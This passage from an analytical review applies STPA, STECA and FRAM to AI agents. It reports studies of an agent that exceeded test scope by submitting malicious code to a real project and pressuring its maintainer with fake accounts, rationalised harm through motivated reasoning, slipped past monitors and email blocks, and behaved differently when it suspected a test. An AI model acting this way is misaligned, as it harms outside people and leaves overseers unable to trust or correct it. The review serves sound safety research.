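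In one scenario, the agent disobeys for a good reason. It has learned that certain patterns in the data predict a bombing better than the supervisors' search terms, so it stops flagging some chats that contain those terms. The supervisors notice and force it to use the terms again, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat. An analyst who treated every refusal as a fault would overlook this danger. But supervisors can't trust an agent just because it claims to know better, since an agent with different goals could make the same claim.

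The case is weak evidence that the prompts find hazards people would otherwise miss. Barrett and colleagues wrote the prompts and invented the agency they applied them to, so it is unsurprising that many of the prompts fitted. They acknowledge that they did not compare their framework with another method.

The prompts also leave out several important situations: interactions between multiple agents, AI systems that modify themselves or their own training, and supervisors who rely on AI to do their job. Barrett and colleagues do not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. They list misaligned goals among the causes but give analysts no method for detecting or correcting them.

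The most serious omission for co-analysis is malicious people inside or outside the system. The example includes plotters who may change their vocabulary, but nobody who plants messages to manipulate the agent or bribes a supervisor. Analysts would have to add such causes themselves, for instance by using STPA-Sec.

### How a developer supervises its own agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a company that develops advanced AI and uses its own agent to write code for its internal systems. Such an agent may be able to change the software the company uses to train, test and monitor AI. The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people cannot reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

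They reconstructed a generic company from public documents, including leading developers' safety policies and risk reports, a Californian law and European rules. They then applied three methods to it.

The first was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Cody Fleming developed at MIT for systems that are still being planned. Analysts read a description of how people intend to run a system and work out who gives which commands and what feedback they need. If the description lacks something the plan requires, they record the gap rather than guess how the company might fill it.

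Carlucci and colleagues recorded about 50 points on which the public description was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents describe technical controls in some detail but are vaguer about who is responsible for them. Four duties have no named holder:

- maintaining the rules on who and what may have access to company systems
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model
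- reporting incidents

The risk assessments and quarterly summaries matter particularly because the law requires them, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible.

Four technical barriers have a similar gap. They include the list of commands an agent may run without approval and the sandbox, a restricted environment in which it works. The documents describe how these barriers operate but not who writes the rules they enforce. If engineers add one exception a week to the list of permitted commands, each may be reasonable, but after a year the agent has 52 new permissions, and nobody has the job of judging them together. Code reviewers may not notice, because they look at one change at a time.

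Authority over deployment is also uneven. A senior safety officer may widen deployment by allowing staff to use a model temporarily before its full audit, but the documents name nobody with matching authority to narrow it.

Carlucci and colleagues make clear that these are gaps in public documents, which a company may have filled internally. Their generic company combines material from several developers, so the findings do not show that any particular developer has all the gaps. Regulators and auditors can still use the findings to ask precise questions, such as who can order a model's withdrawal.

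### Interventions that come too late

Carlucci and colleagues next applied STPA to a control structure with a safety team, a software engineer, the agent and the company's code. One of the eight hazards they list is that the safeguards do not match the agent's abilities. In a related unsafe control action, the safety team stops the agent only after the agent has produced something harmful.

This can happen even if the team makes the right decision. The warning may wait in a queue, or the company's procedure for approving a shutdown may take too long. One developer reported in March 2026 that its monitoring took about 30 minutes to review an agent's activity. If an agent makes a harmful change in its second minute of work, a reviewer who learns of it half an hour later can stop further damage but can't prevent the first change. As with the train's delayed speed reading, a more accurate monitor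 would not solve this timing problem.

Their last method was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for harm that arises when ordinary variations in people's work combine. It assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. The researchers identified four ways in which good safeguards could weaken:

- Staff under pressure to work faster gradually loosen several safeguards at once, so the same problem can pass through all of them.
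- The company upgrades its agent overnight but keeps monitors that it adjusted for the previous model.
- The agent writes more and more of the code and tests, until reviewers judge its new work by the standards of its old work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code and look for what they expect to see.

The last of these can affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The explanation and the code come from the same agent, so the reviewer has less independent information than it seems.

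Carlucci and colleagues also reported discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed, and the other because it turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem. It is reassuring that they discarded some, because keeping every idea makes a list longer but less useful.

The main limitation is that the analysts had no operational data, and they state that they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. FRAM in particular is meant for observing how people actually work, but they had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. They declined to rank the hazards for the same reason. They also acknowledge that other analysts might draw different diagrams and find different hazards. A developer could test several of the findings quite easily, for example by counting the exceptions to its access rules or measuring the time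 between an alert and an intervention.

### From hazards to enforceable rules

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a shortened version of STPA to design safeguards. They list the people an agent could affect, what each values and how the agent could harm those values. They then turn the most important hazards into rules that a separate program can enforce.

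Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a person's calendar, using tools that list events, change events and send emails. Suppose the user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why, revealing the appointment. Nobody has attacked the agent, but an attacker might cause a similar leak by hiding instructions in an event's description.

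Doshi and colleagues propose a rule that an email must not contain event details that the recipient has no right to see. A program outside the agent would check each email the agent tries to send, then allow it, block it or ask the user. A practical advantage of starting from the loss is that the rule applies whether the agent has made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions, so the designers don't need to find out which.

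Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. Without the rules, software quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none among all sequences up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The guarantee depends on accurate labels. If the calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the program will let the email through. They had not yet built the program for a working agent. They limit their proposal to agents with a specific task because it is hard to write precise rules for an agent that can do almost anything.

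### Language models as analysts

Much of the work in STPA is repetitive, so several research teams have asked language models to do part of it. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) queried ChatGPT three times about each of 38 control actions. Prompts with STPA-specific guidance produced more relevant answers, but ChatGPT correctly identified more unsafe control actions with general prompts, perhaps because the specific guidance made it more cautious.

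Later studies were more encouraging about routine tasks. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes language models as effective at working through a checklist of ways a command could go wrong. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues built free software that uses a language model to complete parts of an STPA. They report high accuracy in tests on existing analyses.

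Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured how well language models could find the parts of a control loop in 100 patents. On average, the models found 65.6% of the correct components when asked a single question, such as a request to list all the sensors. Combining their answers to four differently worded questions raised this to 92.1%.

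If the four questions had missed components independently, all four would have missed a given component about 1.4% of the time (0.344⁴). They actually did so 7.9% of the time, which suggests that some components are hard to find however one asks. Repeating the question therefore helps less than it would if the misses were independent. Chen and Fleming also observed that the gains levelled off. Their figures measure how well the models found components, not how many hazards they would find.

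*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that carries out a whole STPA. For each command in the control structure, the tool creates an entry for each of the four types of unsafe control action. The language model must describe a danger or explain why there is none, so it can't skip an entry. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but these counts don't measure how many were correct. The tool creates no entries for anything missing from the control structure.

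Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. One hazard was that someone could receive a report with unresolved errors. Another was that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system, which an attacker might do to hide a weakness they planned to exploit. The researchers used these kinds of hazards to derive principles for the tool, such as keeping a record of every request to the language model.

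They also tested whether language models could rediscover these principles. A pair of Claude models that analysed the tool's design covered 26 of 29, and a weaker pair covered 15, so better models seem to produce more complete analyses. But a program decided whether a text covered a principle by searching for certain wording. When a language model judged the texts, its agreement with the program was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the difference between the pairs may partly reflect how they phrased their answers.

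Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest and group loss scenarios. They warn that this could have influenced which scenarios they considered. Human analysts have blind spots as well, but two teams that use the same model may have the same ones.

### Compared with workshops and evaluations

These studies are good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems and find specific, plausible causes of harm, but much weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods.

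The most relevant comparison for STPA is with expert workshops and discussions, because leading developers' published safety policies relied on them to identify risks in 2025. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. But none of the studies gave the same AI system to two independent teams, one using STPA and the other holding a workshop of similar length. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the findings came from the method or from several weeks of careful thought.

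In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and colleagues (2023) applied both STPA and the older, component-by-component FMEA to the development of image generators. Both methods revealed social and ethical risks. Rismani and colleagues later described STPA as more structured and better at finding hazards that arise from how a company organises its work. Their judgement is useful because they have tried both methods, but it is not an independent test.

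Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Carlucci and colleagues argue that such tests would not have revealed their findings, and this is surely right, because no test of a model can show that nobody is responsible for its sandbox's rules. However, a good auditor might have noticed the same gap without STPA. Evaluations also provide information that STPA can't. An analyst using STPA can note that an agent might behave well only when supervisors are checking, but measuring how often this happens requires tests.

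There is little evidence that AI companies use STPA internally. Three of the researchers in the 2023 study of image generators worked at Google. Google's reliability engineers also use STPA, and Thomas, Klein and Holthaus taught it at a workshop in March 2026, using software outages as their example (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026). No leading developer appears to have published an STPA of its own AI agents.

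Such a developer would be best placed to run a fair test. It could give STPA analysts and a separate expert workshop the design of an internal system as it stood before an unpublished incident, then see which of them identified the cause. EPRI did this with the nuclear plant design. For AI, the test would work only if the participants, and any language models they used, had not already learned what went wrong.

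## Does it work to ignore intent when an attacker or an AI agent adapts?

STPA-Sec starts as an intent-agnostic analysis, in which analysts look for ways harm can occur without first asking whether anyone meant it. Young and Leveson use friendly fire to explain why. A soldier who shoots down a friendly aircraft usually believes it is hostile. The soldier may have lost the aircraft's identification signal by accident, or an enemy may have faked a hostile one. The command to fire is the same in both cases, and investigators may never learn whether anyone caused the mistake deliberately.

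### The case for postponing intent

Young and Leveson's main argument is that engineers know their own system and can change it, but know little about who might attack it. A security team that starts from threats has to guess the attackers' motives, skills and targets, then build barriers against the threats it ranks highest. If the ranking is wrong, the barriers may be useless. Defences against skilled attackers don't necessarily stop unskilled ones. A company might encrypt its network against foreign intelligence services and still lose its data to a caller who talks the help desk into resetting a password.

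Young and Leveson also expect a system to have far fewer vulnerabilities than threats. Closing a vulnerability stops everyone who would have used it, including insiders and unknown attackers. This argument is strong for controls that work against many causes of harm, but much weaker for controls that block only one. In the Stuxnet example, a mechanical speed limiter would work even if the intruder had bribed an operator, whereas a tamper-proof sensor would stop only forged readings.

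They regard an adversary's actions as critical and do not claim that intent is irrelevant, but they want analysts to consider those actions late, once the team understands what the system must protect. The dispute is therefore about whether analysts lose anything by waiting, and whether they then treat an attacker as more than just another source of faults.

### Murphy and Satan

Safety engineers plan for Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. Security engineers have a harder task than programming "Murphy's computer", which produces only random errors and mistakes. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, credits Anderson and Roger Needham with calling this task "programming Satan's computer".

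An opponent looks for the weakest point instead of reaching it only by chance. Suppose a building has 100 doors and one is unlocked. A lost visitor who tries one door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, but a burglar who tries them all is certain to get in.

In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll (2016) argues that the difference between accidents and attacks almost disappears in the most demanding systems. These systems may fail dangerously no more than about once in ten million hours, so engineers have to guard against faults so rare and awkward that they might as well be malicious. At this level, he writes, "Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan, except for coordinated attacks against independent components". Engineers who have designed such a system correctly for safety have therefore already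 covered most attacks that could make it dangerous. If such an attack succeeds, their safety claims were wrong even without an attacker.

His exception covers many systems, because engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining devices that fail independently, and a coordinated attack removes that independence. AI developers also rely on independence when they layer several imperfect safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques fail independently or under shared conditions. If they share those conditions, adding another layer helps less than it seems to.

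Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, replied to Driscoll that attackers differ from faults in more than coordination. They can also strike repeatedly and use each attempt to find weaknesses systematically, so Murphy would have to be "very persistent and energetic". Driscoll answered that faults can be persistent too. He had seen a particularly nasty kind recur several times a minute, with a faulty component giving different information to different parts of a system. His answer addresses only the repetition in Johnson's objection, because a recurring fault does not use earlier failures to find weaknesses.

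A persistent attacker can be dangerous without touching the safety equipment. Peter Ladkin, who began the exchange, wrote that safety functions may be perfect and uncompromised and still not reduce the risk from an intruder enough. Suppose a tank's relief valve opens 999 times out of 1,000, and the pressure rises too high once in ten years. The tank should burst about once in 10,000 years. If an intruder can raise the pressure too high every day, the average time before a burst falls to less than three years, even though the valve works as well as before.

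Driscoll's argument also assumes that engineers have met their target. In his slides, *Murphy Was an Optimist*, he complains that designers dismiss failures as "not credible" when these can happen far more often than the requirements allow, which suggests that engineers often miss the target. AI agents are far from meeting such a target, as Mythos 5's frequent harmful actions in the reconstruction of the PyPI incident show.

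### How far worst-case assumptions help

Defenders of STPA can reply that its analysts already assume a worst-case environment. Leveson defines a vulnerability in the same way as a hazard, so this assumption applies to attacks too. It covers an attacker who chooses the time and place, for example by triggering a car's brakes on an icy bend.

However, the definition assumes the worst case only for the system's surroundings, and an intruder may act inside the system. In 2014, hackers got into a German steel mill's control systems by deceiving staff, then changed the systems so that nobody could shut down a blast furnace. The plant suffered significant damage. If analysts assumed the worst case for every component as well, no design would pass, because the emergency shutdown, its backup and the backup's alarm would all fail together. They therefore need a threat model that sets out which components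 an opponent could reach and what that opponent could do there.

Opponents also react to what defenders do. Draeger and Hahndel (2017) observe in *Simulation-based Unified Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* that analysts usually assess risk as if the system did not change. This approach is quick and often good enough, but it is of limited help when intelligent people or programs inside a system face an equally intelligent adversary with a long-term strategy, because analysts then have to allow for planning, learning and bad decisions.

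Draeger and Hahndel propose simulating many possible histories of a system instead. One model covers both accidents and attacks, and analysts distinguish the two only when they combine the histories into an overall risk. In the building with 100 doors, an analyst would use the same floor plan for the visitor and the burglar, but might average over the doors for the visitor and assume that the burglar finds the unlocked one. This is a sensible compromise because it accounts for intent without requiring a second model. But the simulation can include only the moves its builders have thought of, and no program can calculate Draeger and Hahndel's measure of risk exactly in every case.

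### An agent with its own way of doing things

An AI agent doesn't fully match either side of Driscoll's comparison, because it can search, persist and adapt as an attacker does without intending harm. For example, Mythos 5 looked for an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, treating the security measure like any other obstacle to finishing its task.

An AI agent also has two roles in a control structure, and each raises a different difficulty. In the coding example that Carlucci and colleagues analysed, the agent is a controller because it changes the company's code, and a controlled process because engineers and the safety team direct it.

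A conventional controller follows a rule that its designers wrote. If something blocks a train door controller's "close" command, the controller may repeat the command or raise an alarm, but it won't ask a passenger to push the door. In an STPA model, an agent's goals go where such a rule would normally be. The agent chooses commands that seem likely to get the task done, so if one is blocked, it may try another that nobody listed.

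When the controlled process is an AI agent rather than a tank of gas, it may behave differently if it suspects a test. Its supervisors also often rely on its own account of what it did. The feedback they receive can therefore be misleading even if all the monitoring equipment works.

These differences affect some parts of an STPA much more than others:

| Part of the analysis | Can analysts leave out the agent's goals? | Reason |
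|---|---|---|
| Losses, hazards and constraints | Yes | Stolen data is a loss whatever the agent was trying to achieve |
| Control structure | Mostly | The diagram shows who should direct the agent, but the agent may add connections, for example by opening an account |
| Unsafe control actions | Mostly | Analysts can judge a known command by its effects, but the agent may find other commands |
| Loss scenarios | No | What an agent does after a setback depends on what it is pursuing |
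| Choice of controls | Only if the control makes the harm impossible | The agent may look for a way round anything weaker |

"Goals" here means what the agent tends to pursue, consciously or not. Analysts need only a working account of these goals, and of how hard the agent pursues them, to predict how it will respond to a new obstacle.

### Correcting a false belief

An incident in July 2026 tests how much an agent's goals matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring Mythos 5's hacking ability by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a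 real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", or invented character, in the exercise. An analyst using STPA would naturally write a loss scenario in which the agent attacks a real person because its process model wrongly represents that person as simulated. The obvious remedy is to give the agent better information.

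*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would have worked. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, as if the model had learned earlier in the task that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that it was using the real internet. Mythos 5 resumed the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI system, which had no internet access, simulated the results of its actions, so nobody was at risk.

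The researchers ran 25 trials at each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16. They also asked Mythos 5 directly whether the attack was within scope and would harm a real person. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful. Yet it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. Preparing a further attack counted as continuing, as did attempting or completing one.

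An explicit ban worked much better than stating the facts that justified it. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 trials, though 12% is still a high failure rate for a direct order. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that developers would usually put such an order in their main instructions to a model, not in a summary of its work, so the figure may not apply to an ordinary instruction.

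The results challenge a basic part of the STPA diagram, in which a controller receives feedback, updates its process model and then chooses a command. Mythos 5 seems sometimes to have worked in the opposite direction, adopting whichever belief allowed it to continue. When the researchers asked several models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and Mythos 5 gave the most. In one common example, the model concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Other justifications were circular, such as the argument that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must belong to the exercise.

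All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were random, some would have supported the opposite conclusion, so Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", biased towards completing its task. They suspect training rewarded this habit but don't have enough information about the training process to confirm it.

STPA gives each controller one process model, but Mythos 5 could answer that a real person would be harmed and then act as if that were false. Analysts therefore can't find out which belief governs an agent's actions just by asking it.

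This habit also weakens monitoring. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An agent with biased reasoning can mislead the people in charge without intending to, unlike a human attacker who forges a reading to deceive them.

One limitation of the replays is that they were simulations, so a model that doubted the clarifications would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it so often recognised the simulation, but they believe the problem was too small in Mythos 5 to undermine their main findings. They also relied heavily on the models' answers and written reasoning, which may not reveal what drives the models' behaviour.

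### Two reasons for stopping

Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 other simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning in the runs where the models stopped before doing so.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
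| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but mostly stopped for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, such as being unable to open an account, so it might go further if the task became easier or the model more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task, and this reason would still apply if the obstacles disappeared. An analyst can describe the hazard from behaviour alone, but needs to know a model's reasons to predict what it will do when conditions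 change.

The reasons are only indicative because many runs contained a mixture of them. The low scores of newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from recognising the test.

Still, AISI did not need to understand Mythos 5's reasoning to prevent the incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately tested models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. An analyst who ignored intent could have recorded the hazard that a capable hacking system can reach people outside the exercise. Isolating the test environment would have removed that hazard whatever the model believed. AISI has since concluded that such environments must prevent harm whether or not models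 behave as expected.

An agent is harder to isolate if its job requires the internet, such as answering emails or maintaining public software. Its supervisors have to rely partly on how it responds to information and instructions, so they need to know which goals it tends to pursue.

### When nobody is responsible

Analysts can find the cause of some unsafe conduct without attributing a harmful goal to any agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same model. In two programming tasks, each team had a manager, who divided up the work, and eight programmers.

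One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 each, those treatments would cost $108,000, an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients.

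Teams of agents generally made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In the other programming task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

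Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer had a module to write, and teams tested the complete system less often than single agents did, so they found fewer dangerous results. When teams did find one, they were less likely to fix it. An agent might explain the problem away or treat it as another agent's responsibility.

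To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers used a regression, a statistical method that separates the contributions of several factors. Across all five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a safety scale from 0 to 1. After adjusting for whether anyone had tested the complete system, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 0.039. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

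The figure is less certain than it looks because Srinivasan and colleagues did not assign the behaviours at random, so something else could have made a run both more careful and safer. They also used a language model to label the behaviours, and gave it the safety result for each run's software beforehand. The model had to support every label with a quotation, but the result could still have influenced which behaviours it labelled. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

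The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed one feature of the team at a time:

- A group chat and several forms of mutual review, including reviews focused on safety, did not reliably close the gap.
- Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, often helped, but not for every model.
- A safety specification written by the manager helped inconsistently on its own. It seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more.
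- Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy.

A similar combination worked best when teams of agents running on one of the older models wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. All the models were from Anthropic, so teams of other models may respond differently.

STPA suits this kind of problem well. An analyst would ask which controller enforces the constraint that the software must not miss sepsis cases, and would find that no programmer has that job. The analyst could find this gap without asking whether any agent wanted patients to die. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied had similar gaps. The experiment suggests that information is of little use unless someone has the duty and the authority to act on it, but adding a group chat to the diagram might still look like an improvement because it gives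 everyone more feedback.

Even here, an analyst can't predict the size of the effect from the control structure. With the same model, the same arrangement of manager and programmers produced a 59-point gap on one task and a 3-point gap on another. The agents' tendencies matter too. In the sepsis task, the agents kept too strictly to their assignments, whereas Mythos 5 went far beyond its assignment in the AISI test. An instruction to stay within the assigned task might have reduced the danger in the AISI test but increased it in the sepsis task.

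### Does STPA share FRAM's limit?

FRAM, the last method Carlucci and colleagues applied, assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. For example, code reviewers may be less careful late on a Friday, and the monitoring team may have a backlog at the end of the month. FRAM helps analysts notice that when the two coincide, a dangerous change could get past both the reviewers and the monitoring team. An agent trying to evade supervision could learn when both safeguards are weak and wait until then. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption limits FRAM's use where an agent might have such a strategy, though none of the four patterns they describe requires one.

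FRAM also assumes that most variation in performance comes from people, because technology varies little. Carlucci and colleagues had to override this assumption for the coding agent, and they suggest that FRAM may need an extension for functions that are neither human nor conventional technology.

STPA doesn't require either assumption. Analysts ask what could cause an unsafe control action, and "the agent waits until nobody is watching" is an acceptable answer. In practice, though, they can easily miss adaptation. They examine commands one at a time, so they may overlook a series of individually harmless steps that cause harm together. They usually draw the control structure before they look for causes, so it may omit accounts or tools that an agent adds later. They may also check a countermeasure only against the scenario that prompted it, without asking what an opponent would do next.

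Analysts could reduce this problem by repeating the search for loss scenarios after choosing their controls. In the AISI case, they would propose telling the agent that the maintainer is real, then ask how an agent intent on finishing its task might respond. It might, for example, find a reason to disbelieve them. If they proposed cutting off the internet instead, they would look for other routes out of the test environment.

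The analysis could go on indefinitely, because the attacker or agent may respond to each new control. Analysts can stop early if a control makes the loss impossible, as when a mechanical limiter keeps a centrifuge from overspeeding. Otherwise they need to test the actual agent, as in the AISI replays, and repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the model.

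## Can one scale rate random faults, deliberate attacks and an agent's tendencies?

A company that has to choose between a better valve, stronger passwords and closer supervision of its AI agent would like to rate the risks of valve failure, attack and harmful agent behaviour on one scale, then spend its money where the risk is highest. Tests of the agent produce percentages, which seem comparable to a valve's failure rate.

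Risk combines consequences with likelihood, and the consequences are easier to compare. In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Bishop (2015) accepted that engineers can model the consequences of random and deliberate events in the same way. Bishop objected that likelihood is fairly constant for random events but variable and hard to quantify for deliberate ones.

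### What a probability means in each case

The probability of a random fault is a frequency, such as the share of valves that stick in a year, and publishing it won't change how next year's valves behave.

*Reconciling Malicious and Accidental Risk in Cyber Security*, by Pieters, Lukszo and colleagues, compares attacks on a power grid with storms. Storms are equally frequent whether the grid is strong or weak, but attackers choose whether to attack by considering the resources they would need and whether they would succeed. A new defence therefore changes how often people attack as well as how often they succeed. If attackers give up, the defence reduces risk by more than its strength would suggest. If they move to another part of the grid, it reduces risk by less. Past records can't show which will happen, because nobody has attacked this grid with the new defence in place.

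An AI agent's propensity is expressed as a rate measured under test conditions. For example, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs in the simulated hacking challenges, and that rate was measured with a particular set of tasks, tools and instructions.

An agent doesn't necessarily weigh its chances as an attacker would. In *Propensity Inference*, an AISI study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) placed models in scenarios where they could do something their users would disapprove of. The researchers varied whether the misconduct would achieve anything, and this made little difference to how often it occurred. They treat this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, but caution that the models may not have noticed the change, which was often subtle. If the finding holds, treating such agents as calculating attackers or assigning them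 a fixed failure rate would predict their behaviour badly.

### An attacker who can do research

Analysts of terrorism in the United States commonly calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if attempted, and the harm it would do. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend this use of probability in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Brown and Cox (2011) use invented examples to argue against it in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

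In the main example, an attacker can carry out attack A or attack B, but not both. Both sides know that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would cut deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut deaths at either to 200,000.

The attacker wants only to succeed, so an analyst would predict attack B and recommend defending its target. That defence would save an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence would save only 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

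Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker chooses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Defending only B still saves 540,000 lives, because it does nothing against A. Splitting the defence now saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000. The better decision has changed from defending only B to splitting the defence, even though the defender's estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct.

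Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, some attackers are highly trained and others are not:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as easy as A for either group. A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who knows only the totals would conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences drive elite attackers to B, more of their attacks will succeed.

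An estimate can also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Suppose a defender ranks five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker might choose the third attack because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two are probably too difficult. The ranking is then self-defeating, since the attacks at the top will not happen. A less confident attacker might trust the defender's experts and choose whichever attack they consider most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and a random one would have been just as accurate if the attacker had trusted it.

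### The case for estimating anyway

Ezell and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that attackers adapt, and propose that analysts estimate probabilities for the current defences and re-estimate them when the defences change. They argue that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, whether it concerns terrorism, a natural disaster or an engineering failure. They also recommend asking experts to compare attacks, because judging which of two is more likely is easier than giving an absolute probability for either.

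Their best argument is that refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. In 1951, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When the State Department asked what this meant, Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the department had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged between 80 to 20 in favour and 80 to 20 against.

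Re-estimating after each new defence does not help in the example with attacks A and B, because there the attacker's knowledge changes and the defences do not. Ezell and a colleague responded in a letter that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on a real scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of something the attacker knows but the analysts don't. They added that a single counterexample, however small, refutes a general claim.

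Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but their examples don't show how often the usual calculation leads to a bad decision in practice. Their own solution still uses the figures 0.3 and 0.6, and their example gives the attacker's choice a probability, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, once the analyst knows which research is possible. Their argument therefore counts much more against giving the attacker's choice a single fixed probability than against using probabilities at all.

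### Combining the numbers

Even if every estimate is correct, analysts need different arithmetic for faults and attacks. The difference appears at an OR gate, where any one of several causes is enough to produce the event.

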